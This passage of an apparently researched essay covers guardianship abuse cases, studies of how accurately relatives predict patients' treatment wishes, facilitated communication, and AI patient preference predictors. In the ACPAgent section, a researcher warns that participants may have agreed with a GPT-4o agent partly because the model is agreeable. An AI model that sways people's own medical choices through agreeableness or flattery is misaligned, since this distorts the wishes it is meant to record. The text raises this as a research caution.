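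Parks moved the couple to a care home and sold their property. Their daughter, who lived nearby, came to visit and found them gone. She complained to officials for many months, but they did not seriously investigate until after local journalists reported on Parks in 2015.

Nevada had the usual safeguards on paper, but in the Norths' case the emergency procedure delayed the notice, two short letters replaced a proper assessment, and the court appointed Parks without hearing from them. Although the court could also review her bills, prosecutors later accused Parks and her associates of using guardianship to exploit more than 150 people, partly by charging them for unnecessary work and billing several of them for the same hours.

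Parks pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison for exploitation, theft and perjury. Business Insider quotes one of her wards, Barbara Neely, as saying she had felt "buried alive".

### Rebecca Fierle

Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian in Orlando, had about 450 wards across Florida. She placed a do-not-resuscitate order on one of them, Steven Stryker, a 75-year-old who had trouble swallowing. Investigators found that Stryker had said he wanted to live, and that Fierle refused to cancel the order when others objected. He died in a Tampa hospital in May 2019 after staff followed the order.

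Fierle got many of her wards through hospitals. A patient who cannot consent to a move and has no relative to arrange one may stay in a hospital bed for months, and a guardian can arrange the move. The Associated Press had described the same practice in 1987, when some Baltimore hospitals moved patients to nursing homes before a judge had approved the guardianship. The Orange County comptroller found that one hospital company had paid Fierle nearly $4 million over about ten years. The judges who appointed her did not know about these payments.

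Florida guardians could sign a do-not-resuscitate order without a judge's approval. Fierle's wards were also spread over many counties, so each court saw only its own part of her caseload. The case came to light because Stryker's daughter complained to the state. Fierle gave up her guardianship work in 2019. Prosecutors charged her with abuse and neglect the next year, but a trial in 2022 ended without a verdict. Florida has since required guardians to get a judge's permission before signing such an order.

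### Why abuse goes unnoticed

Fierle had two clients with different interests, the hospital and the patient. The same kind of conflict appears throughout GAO's cases. A social worker in Kansas was guardian, therapist and landlord to the same woman. As her guardian, he paid himself more than $100,000 of her money, some of it for "therapy" that a court later found to be sexual abuse. A guardian in Washington State hid a man's will and filed motions against his written wishes, which earned her $20,000 in fees. She received a disciplinary letter and remained guardian for 86 people.

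Professional guardians earn more by taking on more wards, and in 1987 reporters found one with 400. Even an honest guardian with that many would have to make more than one visit every day to see each ward once a year. One guardian in Washington left a ward without a visit for eight months. Public guardians have no profit motive, but they face the same difficulty because they must take people who have nobody else. Some social workers in public offices had several hundred cases each.

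The annual report is supposed to reveal such problems, but it can do so only if someone reads it. A Colorado guardian filed no interim financial reports for three years. When the family complained, court examiners said they lacked the time and knowledge to deal with it. In San Diego, judges regularly approved the accounts of a lawyer who was stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars from his ward. A friend became suspicious only after the ward had died. Outsiders uncovered other cases by chance. The Kansas couple's abuse ended after children on a school bus saw residents of the couple's group home working naked on a farm.

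Wards have the most reason to complain about a guardianship but may no longer be able to. In 1987 some states did not let wards hire lawyers, because a court had already found them incompetent. Even where the law allows it, the guardian may control the money that would pay the lawyer. Vivian Steiner, a 68-year-old woman in a Colorado nursing home, wrote to the judge who had placed her under guardianship to say that she had recovered. He did not answer, and told the Associated Press that the matter was finished "unless someone calls it to the court's attention".

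The guardian can tell the court what the ward wants. In Washington, DC, a lawyer failed to pay the property taxes on her ward's house, and the city auctioned it. The ward became homeless, and the lawyer wrote to the court that the woman preferred to live in city shelters.

### Why nobody knows how common abuse is

Courts can't calculate a rate of abuse without knowing how many people have guardians, and most states don't know. In 2016 the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that assists state courts, surveyed states and territories about guardianship. Of the 51 that replied, 39 had some data, but none could supply everything the center asked for, including the number of guardians removed by courts or charged by prosecutors. Teaster and colleagues found that by 2023 at least 14 states could readily produce a total number of guardianship cases, but no state expert they spoke to could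 provide the number of confirmed abuse cases.

One reason is that courts design their record systems for cases that end with a judgment, but a guardianship continues after the judgment and may last for decades. Many local courts keep their own records, some on paper, and a clerk may list a case as closed on the day the judge appoints the guardian. New Mexico has had to go through more than 24,000 "closed" cases to find out which of the people placed under guardianship were still alive, according to *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019).

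The national figures are therefore estimates, and not all of them measure the same thing. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* traces three of them.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Elderly people under guardianship |
| 2011 | 1.5 million | Active adult guardianship cases, estimated from four states |
| 2016 | 1.3 million | Active adult guardianship or conservatorship cases |

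Officials and journalists still cite the 2016 figure of 1.3 million, usually with the claim that guardians control $50 billion. The Senate Special Committee on Aging took both numbers, now ten years old, from a background paper that the National Center for State Courts published on 30 November 2016. The center's wording is more careful than most later versions. Boyko (2018), in *Written Testimony to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging*, gave the center's estimates as 1.3 million cases and "at least" $50 billion. There may be fewer people than cases, since one person can have one case about their care and another about their money.

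The $50 billion estimate is plausible. Minnesota, which has under 2% of the country's population, recorded $909 million under conservatorship in 2015. If other states had the same amount per resident, the national total would be about $53 billion. But Minnesota was one of the few states with such a figure, and the center may have used it for its estimate, so the match is only weak confirmation.

Minnesota also offers the closest thing to a rate of financial abuse. Its conservators, who manage money but not personal care, must enter every transaction in an online system. State auditors compare the first year's accounts, and later ones at intervals, with bank statements and receipts. In *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Boyko reported the results for January to October 2016, when she managed the program. Auditors found no problems in 17% of cases, minor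 or technical errors in 48%, and more serious accounting problems but no sign of loss in 23%. In the remaining 12%, they were worried about missing money, loans or improper spending. One conservator had bought a pickup truck with expensive accessories for a person in a nursing home who had no driver's license.

The true rate of theft could be lower than 12%, because some of the worrying transactions turned out to have innocent explanations and local staff could refer suspicious accounts for audit, which would raise the figure. It could also be higher, because conservators knew that auditors would check their accounts and could have hidden theft with convincing forged receipts. Financial audits also reveal little about neglect. Auditors were worried about losses in 8.3% of a separate set of more than 1,300 Minnesota accounts.

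Researchers hoped to find the worst cases without auditing everyone. They derived ten warning signs from the 1,300 accounts, such as more than 12 payments for vehicle expenses in a year, and these signs identified 80% of the worst cases. When the researchers tried them on about a year of new accounts, the signs no longer clearly distinguished the worst cases from the rest.

### The case for guardianship

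Even harsh critics of the system say most guardians are honest, and the Senate Special Committee on Aging called most of them "selfless, dedicated individuals". A guardian can pay rent for someone who no longer understands what rent is, or consent to an operation that a hospital would otherwise delay. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, described a conservator who found a pastor trying to take a woman's money and called the police in time to stop him.

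The Virginia Department for Aging and Rehabilitative Services' *Biennial Report* (2026) describes a public program for adults who lack capacity, have no one willing and able to decide for them, and cannot afford to pay a guardian. The program can serve up to 1,349 people. If guardianship were abolished, someone would still have to decide about their treatment, and they would still have no relative or friend to do it.

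Abuse is also common outside guardianship. About one in six older people living in the community is abused each year, according to research that Teaster and colleagues reviewed. In the press reports they examined, people lost money more often through powers of attorney than through guardianship, and the culprits were more often relatives or carers who were not guardians. A power of attorney is a private document that lets one person act for another without a court's involvement.

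One of the worst cases in GAO's 2010 report fits this pattern. A Missouri taxi driver convicted of armed robbery befriended a wealthy antiques dealer who had Alzheimer's disease. He gained control through a series of legal documents, took more than $640,000 and kept the man in a filthy basement. GAO called the driver a guardian, but law enforcement officials said no probate hearing had taken place, partly because the victim appeared to consent. A hearing might have revealed the driver's criminal record, although GAO's other cases show that a judge might not have checked.

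To find out whether guardianship protects people on balance, researchers would have to compare people who have guardians with similar people who do not. Teaster and colleagues list this comparison among the unanswered questions. People under guardianship are usually more impaired and have fewer people to rely on, so a higher rate of abuse among them would not show that guardianship caused it.

### Reforms

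Since 1987 most reforms have tried to make guardianship harder to impose and easier to supervise. States have added rights to notice and representation, encouraged limited orders and created certification programs. Their effect is uncertain. In 1987 nearly half of the files lacked proper accounts. In 2014, 43% of guardianship cases in a sample of 27 Texas counties did not comply with court requirements. These figures measure different things, but they give little reason to think the new laws had solved the problem.

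Texas has had a state audit program since 2019. In 2025 it began asking courts to report their corrections 180 days after a review of their files. The Texas Judicial Branch acknowledges that some replies were late or incomplete. Five states or counties tried to adapt Minnesota's accounting software, but by 2018 Iowa and New Mexico had stopped work on it, mainly for lack of money and staff. New Mexico used outside auditors instead.

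Nevada made a larger change after the Parks case by giving people facing guardianship a right to a lawyer. A lawyer who argues for what the client wants could have helped with several of the failures in the Norths' case by questioning the medical letters and telling the judge what the couple thought. In 2025 the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada represented 3,645 people, about 10% more than the year before, but that figure does not show how many kept their rights or avoided abuse.

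Britney Spears's conservatorship, which ended in 2021, led to a similar reform in California. A law passed that year lets people in conservatorship cases choose their own lawyer, even when their capacity to do so is in doubt. A federal bill, the Guardianship Bill of Rights Act, would guarantee lawyers nationally and set standards for states that receive certain grants. Senator Tammy Duckworth introduced it in March 2026, and it has not advanced since, according to Congress.wiki's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026).

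### Results of supported decision-making

Many reformers would rather avoid guardianship by using supported decision-making, in which the person keeps the right to decide. This approach has spread through state law despite limited evidence about its results. In one of the first American pilots, which began in Massachusetts in 2014, nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities chose supporters and signed agreements. Evaluators found no abuse and reported that participants had become more confident and engaged in their decisions. A court ended one man's guardianship. But the pilot had no comparison group, and all nine participants had supporters they trusted, whom isolated people lack.

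Stronger evidence comes from psychiatry. Patients who are well can write down, often with help from staff, how they want to be treated in a future crisis. In 2016 de Jong and colleagues combined four randomized trials of such plans and found that they reduced compulsory hospital admissions by 23%. These patients could state their wishes clearly much of the time, so the result is encouraging for people whose capacity comes and goes, but it shows little about someone who has never used language.

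Critics worry that a supporter can take control while appearing only to help. Nina Kohn, a law professor, and two colleagues argued in 2013 that too little research existed to show whether supported people were really making their own decisions. For example, a sister who explains a lease can leave out the bad parts. If the person she is helping signs it, the decision is officially their own, and it may be harder to challenge than a guardian's. The taxi driver in Missouri also had his victim's apparent consent.

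Supporters have less formal power than guardians. They generally can't sign for the person they support or sell the person's house, and the person can end the agreement. But a person who depends on the supporter for food or company may not feel free to end it, and supporters don't usually have to file accounts with a court. Texas requires anyone who knows of an agreement and suspects the supporter of abuse to report it, but this helps only if the person sometimes sees someone other than the supporter.

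## Experiments on how accurately relatives and helpers speak for someone else

An honest guardian can still get a person's wishes wrong. Substituted judgment works only if the proxy knows what the person would have chosen, and researchers have tested for decades whether relatives do. Most of the experiments concern life-saving treatment, because relatives often have to decide about it for patients who are unconscious or have dementia.

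### The standard experiment

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they ask people who still have capacity to imagine losing it. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, give a typical question. A stroke has left you in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake up. Would you have wanted the doctor to try to revive you if your heart stopped? The patient answers, a relative separately predicts the answer, and the researchers count how often the two match.

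The same three researchers had pooled the results of these experiments in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 16 studies, 2,595 patients and their proxies gave 19,526 paired responses to 151 scenarios. The proxies were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between yes and no.

Proxies were more accurate in some scenarios than others. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* (Bravo, Arcand and colleagues, 2012) gives the review's figures as 79% for treatment in the patient's current health and 58% for treatment in dementia. The patients still had capacity in their current health, so they did not need a proxy for those decisions. Proxies were only slightly better than chance in the dementia scenarios, although dementia is one of the main reasons people need a proxy.

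A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found much the same overall accuracy. It collected 34 articles, most of which tested how well proxies could predict a person's preferences or values. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies fell between 64% and 75%. The highest and lowest figures, 100% and 33%, both came from one experiment with 14 pairs. All eight proxies who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with two of the six who heard only a spoken description.

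Relatives may be less accurate in real decisions than in these exercises. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that a relative at the bedside is under stress and may find it harder to take in the medical facts. But replacing relatives with doctors would probably not help, since several studies found that doctors predicted patients' wishes even less accurately.

### Choosing a proxy and talking in advance

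In the 2006 review, proxies were no more accurate when patients had chosen them, or when patient and proxy had been encouraged to talk beforehand.

It is also unclear which relative would be best. In the studies Clayton and colleagues reviewed, wives predicted better than husbands, and spouses predicted better than adult children. But a study of Saudi hospital staff, patients and companions found that brothers and sisters were the most accurate about which treatment outcomes a relative would find unacceptable. The law usually ranks relatives by how closely they are related to the patient, which may have little to do with what they know about the patient's wishes.

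The evidence on whether talking with the patient makes proxies more accurate is more mixed than the 2006 result suggests. Some studies found that proxies who had discussed end-of-life care with the patient were more accurate, but families who have these conversations may differ in other ways from those who do not. Randomized trials avoid this problem, and Bravo and colleagues describe five.

In one trial, proxies heard older women discuss their values before predicting their choices in 30 situations. In 27 of the situations, their predictions were not significantly better than a control group's. In their review, Clayton and colleagues nevertheless count this trial as evidence that listening helps. In another trial, patients filled in a form about their wishes in front of their proxy and explained their reasons, but this did not make the proxy more accurate. Two other trials had unclear results,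 one because it was very small and the other because it let patients decide whether to involve their proxy.

The fifth trial, of 171 pairs, had a much better result. In one of its three groups, pairs attended two sessions with a trained nurse, who first explained end-of-life decisions and then helped them talk through different scenarios. Proxies in this group were 84.5% accurate, compared with 50% and 58% in the other two. One of those other groups had the patient's written directive, so the conversations seem to have been more useful than the document. Repeated, guided discussion looks promising, but most of the evidence for it comes from one trial. Ten years later, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, still concluded that no method reliably improved accuracy.

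### When 96% agreement means little

If 95 out of 100 patients want a treatment, a proxy who knows nothing about them can say yes every time and be right in 95 cases. A high rate of agreement between proxies and patients may therefore show only that most patients want the same thing.

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a paper also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department and a relative or friend of each. None of the patients was there for a stroke. In the first hypothetical scenario, the patient has had a stroke and can have either tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment.

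| | Patient wanted tPA | Patient refused tPA |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy chose tPA | 191 | 4 |
| Proxy refused tPA | 4 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. The statistic Cohen's kappa compares this figure with the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 if every pair agrees and 0 if pairs agree only as often as expected by chance.

To find the chance level, suppose that the proxies' answers had nothing to do with the patients' answers. Of the 200 patients, 195 wanted tPA, which is 97.5%, and the same number of proxies chose it. Both members of a pair would then say yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of cases, and both would say no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, about 95.1%. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

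kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

The proxies' answers matched the patients' in 192 cases, compared with about 190 expected by chance. Only five patients refused the drug, and the proxies identified one of them. A stranger who always said yes would have been right about 195 patients, three more than the proxies.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates agreement here. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa can be very low even though most pairs agree, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. Another measure, designed to avoid this, gave 0.96. The 96% is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients would get the treatment they wanted. Kappa is a better guide to whether proxies knew anything about their own patient, although it is unstable with so few refusals. If the proxies had identified two of the five patients who refused instead of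 one, with the same number of refusals overall, kappa would have been 0.38.

The study's other scenarios had more patients with a minority view, and the proxies still had trouble identifying them.

| Choice | Agreement | Kappa | Patients with the less common wish | Number their proxies identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 5 refused tPA | 1 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 19 wanted the procedure | 2 |
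| tPA or a trial with fixed odds of each treatment | 74% | 0.11 | 43 wanted the trial | 9 |
| tPA or a trial that favours whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | −0.02 | 84 refused the trial | 41 |

In the last scenario, the proxies predicted the patient's choice no better than chance, but their average confidence that they had matched it was 7.5 out of 10.

Older couples in Switzerland were overconfident too. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 or over about what they and their partners wanted at the end of life. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but only 35% to 81% gave exactly the right answer, depending on the question. When asked about the place of death, 42% could not say whether it was important to their partner.

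The 81% was for a question about stopping life-prolonging treatment when recovery was unlikely. About 95% of the respondents wanted to stop, so predicting that every partner agreed with the majority would have been right about 95% of the time. Some people answered that they had no idea, which lowered the accuracy figure, but even among those who made a prediction, only about 91% were right.

Proxies are most useful when a person wants something unusual, since anyone can guess the usual answer, but the stroke study's proxies did worst in these cases. Value aggregation that relied on proxies like these could get the majority's wishes about right and still miss the minority's. Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple rule based on opinion polls was as accurate as relatives, which is one reason some researchers want software to predict patients' preferences.

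### Predicting one's own wishes

Proxies often fill gaps in their knowledge with their own preferences, which psychologists call projection. The Saudi study, *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues, 2019), measured this directly. In it, 90 pairs of relatives ranked 47 statements about dying, such as not wanting to die alone or wanting to keep their sense of humour. Each person ranked the statements once for themselves and once as they thought their relative would.

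The researchers then calculated correlations between the rankings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. On average, the predictions correlated more strongly with the predictor's own ranking (0.68) than with the relative's (0.42).

Projection can be reasonable because relatives often share a religion, a background and a view of medicine, which makes a person's own wishes some evidence of what a brother or wife would want. When Hammami and colleagues adjusted for the predictors' own views, the correlation between their predictions and their relatives' rankings fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The remaining correlation suggests that people knew a little about their relatives' specific wishes. The participants were mostly healthy, with an average age of 35, and couples who have faced serious illness together might know each other's wishes better.

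### Putting welfare before wishes

A proxy may also predict a person's wishes and then decide against them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, designed an experiment that could separate prediction from decision. They asked 153 people in Britain to imagine a life-threatening illness and a treatment that might restore full health. If the treatment failed, the patient would survive but be bedbound or unaware. The chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and participants said at each step whether they would accept the treatment. They did this for themselves, on behalf of their partner, and as a prediction of what their partner would choose.

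Participants predicted that their partners would make much the same choices as they would for themselves. But when deciding for their partners, they accepted treatment with a chance of success about five percentage points lower than they thought their partners would accept. Not knowing what their partners wanted cannot explain this gap, because the researchers compared participants' decisions with their own predictions. The partners did not take part, so the experiment does not show whether the predictions were right.

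The same researchers interviewed 12 older couples for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020). Most said a proxy should follow the patient's wishes and that they had tried to, but some admitted to doing something else. One woman chose treatment for her husband at worse odds because she was afraid of losing him, though she doubted he would take the same risk himself. A man said if his wife had asked for doctors to keep resuscitating her on a dementia ward, there might come a point when he should overrule her.

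People who have made these decisions in real life give similar accounts. Howard and colleagues asked 26 people who had recently made decisions for an incapacitated adult whether they would use software that predicted the patient's wishes. Five said no because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Hammami and colleagues cite an American study in which 78% of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences. In Japan, proxies most often based their decisions on the patient's suffering, according to *Cross-sectional survey of surrogate decision-making in Japanese medical practice*. They relied less often on what they presumed the patient wanted, either because they could not guess it or chose not to use it.

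What people think is good for a patient may depend on the patient's disability. In Nicholas, Langa and colleagues' *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (2024), a national sample of Americans read about hospitalized older adults and said what a proxy should do. The researchers varied whether the patient had dementia and what plans they had made. Respondents were much less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment for patients with dementia. They leaned towards comfort care even when the patient had asked in writing for treatment to prolong life, according to CU Anschutz's *How do surrogates make treatment decisions for patients with dementia*, a university summary of the experiment. For patients without dementia, they leaned towards treatment even against a written request for comfort care. The respondents were members of the public judging invented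 patients, and they might respect a written request more if it came from their own mother.

A proxy who puts welfare first may be doing nothing wrong. Washington's guardianship law sometimes requires it, and many patients are happy to give their families some leeway. In one survey that Hammami and colleagues cite, 67% of US veterans wanted their written directives to serve as general guidelines, not binding instructions. The difficulty for value aggregation is that you can't tell from a proxy's answer what it is based on. An AI that recorded "she would want the treatment" could be recording her wish, her husband's idea of her welfare, or his fear of losing her.

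### Facilitated communication

Helpers can also speak in a person's place without realizing it, as many did with facilitated communication. In this method, a helper called a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while that person types. It spread through schools and care homes in the United States in the early 1990s, mostly for autistic people who spoke little or not at all. People who had never used language began to type fluent sentences, and many parents and teachers believed they were hearing from these people for the first time.

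Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested whether disabled people or their facilitators were writing the typed messages. They studied 12 people from an autism program in New York State with nine of their regular facilitators. The disabled person looked at a picture of an everyday object and then typed its name with the facilitator's help. The facilitator sometimes saw the same picture, sometimes a different one and sometimes none, and neither person could see what the other was looking at.

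The typed answers were correct only when both people had seen the same picture. If the disabled person saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, the typed answer might be "cup", but it was never "key". Many other controlled tests had the same result. Defenders of the method replied that autistic people may struggle to find words or may freeze when strangers test them. That could explain wrong answers or silence, but not how a person typed the name of something that only the facilitator had seen.

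The facilitators believed the messages came from the people they were helping. Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, facilitated messages in which a teenage girl appeared to accuse her family of sexual abuse. When the communication specialist Howard Shane showed Boynton and the girl different pictures, the typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. Boynton was shocked, gave up the method and later campaigned against it. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) reproduced the effect with ordinary volunteers. Each volunteer answered simple questions by trying to sense another person's finger movements and pressing the key that person seemed to want. The other person had not heard the questions, but the volunteers' answers were still mostly correct, and the volunteers believed the answers came partly from the other person.

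These tests showed that the messages came from the facilitators, but not that the disabled people had nothing to say. Some people who cannot speak communicate independently with picture boards or eye-tracking devices. Facilitated communication may even have made those people harder to understand, because everyone was listening to the facilitator.

The facilitators' sincerity made the mistake harder to catch. They knew the person well, cared about them and would have passed any check for dishonesty, including the kind of audit courts use to find stolen money. The picture test worked because someone else knew the right answer and the result did not depend on the facilitator's honesty or confidence.

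### People whose answers nobody can check

The experiments on relatives also needed a right answer from the patient, so the patients were people who could understand a scenario and say what they wanted. A few studies went somewhat further and included people with cognitive impairment. In one from Hong Kong, which Clayton and colleagues include, carers predicted whether an older person would want to live in residential care. They were correct for 79.5% of people without cognitive impairment and 62.5% of people with it. The carers may have known less about the people with impairment, or those people may have answered less consistently.

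None of these experiments measured how accurately a proxy speaks for someone who has never had capacity. The 68% average and the 58% for dementia are not estimates for that group, because the relatives were predicting answers that the patients could give. Proxies for this group could do worse, since they have no earlier statements or decisions to rely on. They could also do better on everyday matters. A mother who has fed and dressed her son for thirty years may know which music calms him, even if nobody could say what he would think about a breathing machine.

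Researchers could test part of this knowledge by asking a carer which of two foods or activities a person will reach for, and then watching. That would check predictions about immediate likes, but it would not show what the person would want after learning more and thinking for longer, which CEV requires. The picture test could show whether a message came from the person, but only if the person produces one. For someone who produces none, a proxy who understands them well and a proxy who projects their own wishes onto them could give equally confident answers, and researchers could not tell the two apart with this kind of experiment.

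## Tests of AI models that predict what a person would want

Because relatives predict a patient's wishes correctly only about 68% of the time, some researchers want software to make the predictions, or at least to advise the relatives. They have proposed two main designs. One infers a person's wishes from what similar people want, and the other from the person's own writings and records. Early versions have done about as well as relatives or slightly better, but researchers have tested them only on people who could say what they wanted.

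### The two designs

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the first design, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as each person's age, religion and education. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes. If a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer caught a chest infection and could not decide about intensive care, the model would predict her wishes from the answers of thousands of people like her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three ways a hospital could use the prediction. It could be a topic for doctors and relatives to discuss, a default that relatives may reject, or a default that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts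 with the patient's values.

Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of a group. A young woman might want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube even if most women her age would not. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed the second design to meet this objection. Developers would take a language model already trained on a large amount of general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and any questionnaires the patient filled in earlier. They could make the medical records count for more than, say, the patient's shopping history by training the model on those records more times. Relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would choose, how certain the patient would be, and how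 much say the patient would want the family to have.

### Accuracy so far

In March 2025, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues knew of no working prototype of a patient preference predictor for clinical use (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). The first predictor built with machine learning appeared that September, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The researchers used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland from a large European survey of ageing. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The first model used demographic facts, the second used information that hospitals usually have on file, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. The most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time,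 and all three predicted better than the participants' partners did.

The comparison with partners is more informative than the one with the 68% average, because the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. But as in the stroke study, part of the accuracy could come from many people giving the same answer. The third model was also simpler than the one Earp and colleagues had in mind, because it learned from survey data rather than a person's own writing.

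A prototype from Singapore called ACPAgent comes closer to their idea. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 or over which activities they valued, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. Each person then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided whether they would want resuscitation before seeing what the agent recommended for them. The agent was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers put each person's stated preferences and latest feedback into its instructions and did not fine-tune it.

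The results are usually summarized as 86.7% agreement between participants and the agent. That figure includes nine decisions in which the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen and the participant then changed their mind to agree with it. The paper lists every choice, which allows two stricter comparisons.

| Measure | Decisions out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant said they agreed with the agent | 65 | 86.7% |
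| Agent's recommendation matched the participant's own choice | 56 | 74.7% |
| Most common answer to each scenario matched the participant's own choice | 53 | 70.7% |

The rule in the last row gives everyone the same answer and uses no personal information. It has the benefit of hindsight, because nobody knew the most common answers beforehand. But the agent, which was given each person's values, matched only three more decisions than the rule did. The study did not test human proxies, so it does not show whether a husband or daughter would have done better.

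Kenny Choo, who led the research, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success. People may agree with a system because it captured their values, he says, but also because they trust machines too much or because the model is agreeable. "If a system supplies the words, it also shapes them," he says. Facilitated communication had a similar problem, since listeners took the helper's words for the disabled person's own. The participants in Singapore could argue with the agent, which a patient in a coma cannot do. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a web page from the National University of Singapore, gives the same 86.7% for what appears to be the same prototype but omits Choo's warning. The university is now developing the system further, partly to help people who are growing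 old alone.

Even a perfect record of someone's past wishes would not allow perfect predictions, because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients change their minds about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. These changes limit the accuracy of relatives' predictions as much as that of software.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

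Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized design fails whether or not the patient left evidence. Its supporters want it to be accurate and to base its answer on the patient's own values. If the patient once wrote to a friend about life on a ventilator, the model may give the right answer. But the relatives would do better to read the message, because fine-tuning discards who the patient was writing to, when, and whether they were joking.

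If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns in its general training data. Marchegiani imagines a case in which people who order Chinese food and watch horror films are more likely to refuse life support. A model could use this pattern and be right, but its answer would be based on other people's choices, as in the older design. Relatives might not realize this, because the answer would sound like the patient and come from a system trained on the patient's own words.

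Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's messages and records for relevant statements. The AI would show them word for word, with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The relatives and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

A month earlier, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who invented the personalized design, had answered more than 15 published critiques in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They accept that language models can give different answers when the same question is reworded, but point out that people do this too. They cite research in which a model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart. Marchegiani replies that this model had the interview text in its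 input, while a fine-tuned model would have to rely on what it retained from years of messages and would almost certainly do worse.

Earp and colleagues also argue that no method can establish with certainty what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. The patient cannot confirm the answer, and may die or recover with different views. They recommend comparing methods on people who can still answer, including people about to lose capacity. They note that Starke and Jox, two of the critics who doubted that the technology would work, later helped build the Swiss model.

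Marchegiani's argument is strongest where the patient left no evidence, because a confident answer in the patient's own style hides that it is a guess. Some patients might accept the guess. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want doctors to use a preference predictor if an accident left them unable to decide. Those respondents may have cared more about getting the right treatment than about how it was chosen.

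The other half of the dilemma is weaker. Evidence of what a patient would want often consists of many small remarks about independence, religion or fear of hospitals. Marchegiani leaves relatives to combine these remarks, but relatives tend to assume that the patient thinks as they do. Researchers could test whether a model does better by giving the same remarks to relatives and to a model, then comparing their predictions with the patient's own answer.

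### Predicting for someone who has never used language

A person who has never written or spoken always falls into the second half of Marchegiani's dilemma. In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues suggest questioning relatives and others close to the person, which does not require the person's own words, and letting the algorithm weigh the answers. This could cancel out some individual mistakes, but not a mistake that everyone around the person shares. If all the carers assume that a man is content because he is quiet, a model trained on their answers will probably predict that he is content.

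Medical and institutional records are another possible source. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that these records reflect the institution's point of view and often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. For example, a model trained on the Virginia Colony's file on Carrie Buck would have learned a lot about Albert Priddy's opinions but almost nothing about what Buck wanted.

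Population surveys do not help much either, because they only include people who can answer questions. Researchers could survey people with milder intellectual disabilities, but their wishes may differ from those of someone with a profound disability. The most direct evidence would be the person's behaviour, such as what they reach for, turn away from or smile at. Marchegiani mentions the objection that models trained on text miss gestures, expressions and tone of voice. A model could in principle learn from video instead. Neither the Swiss model nor ACPAgent used this kind of evidence.

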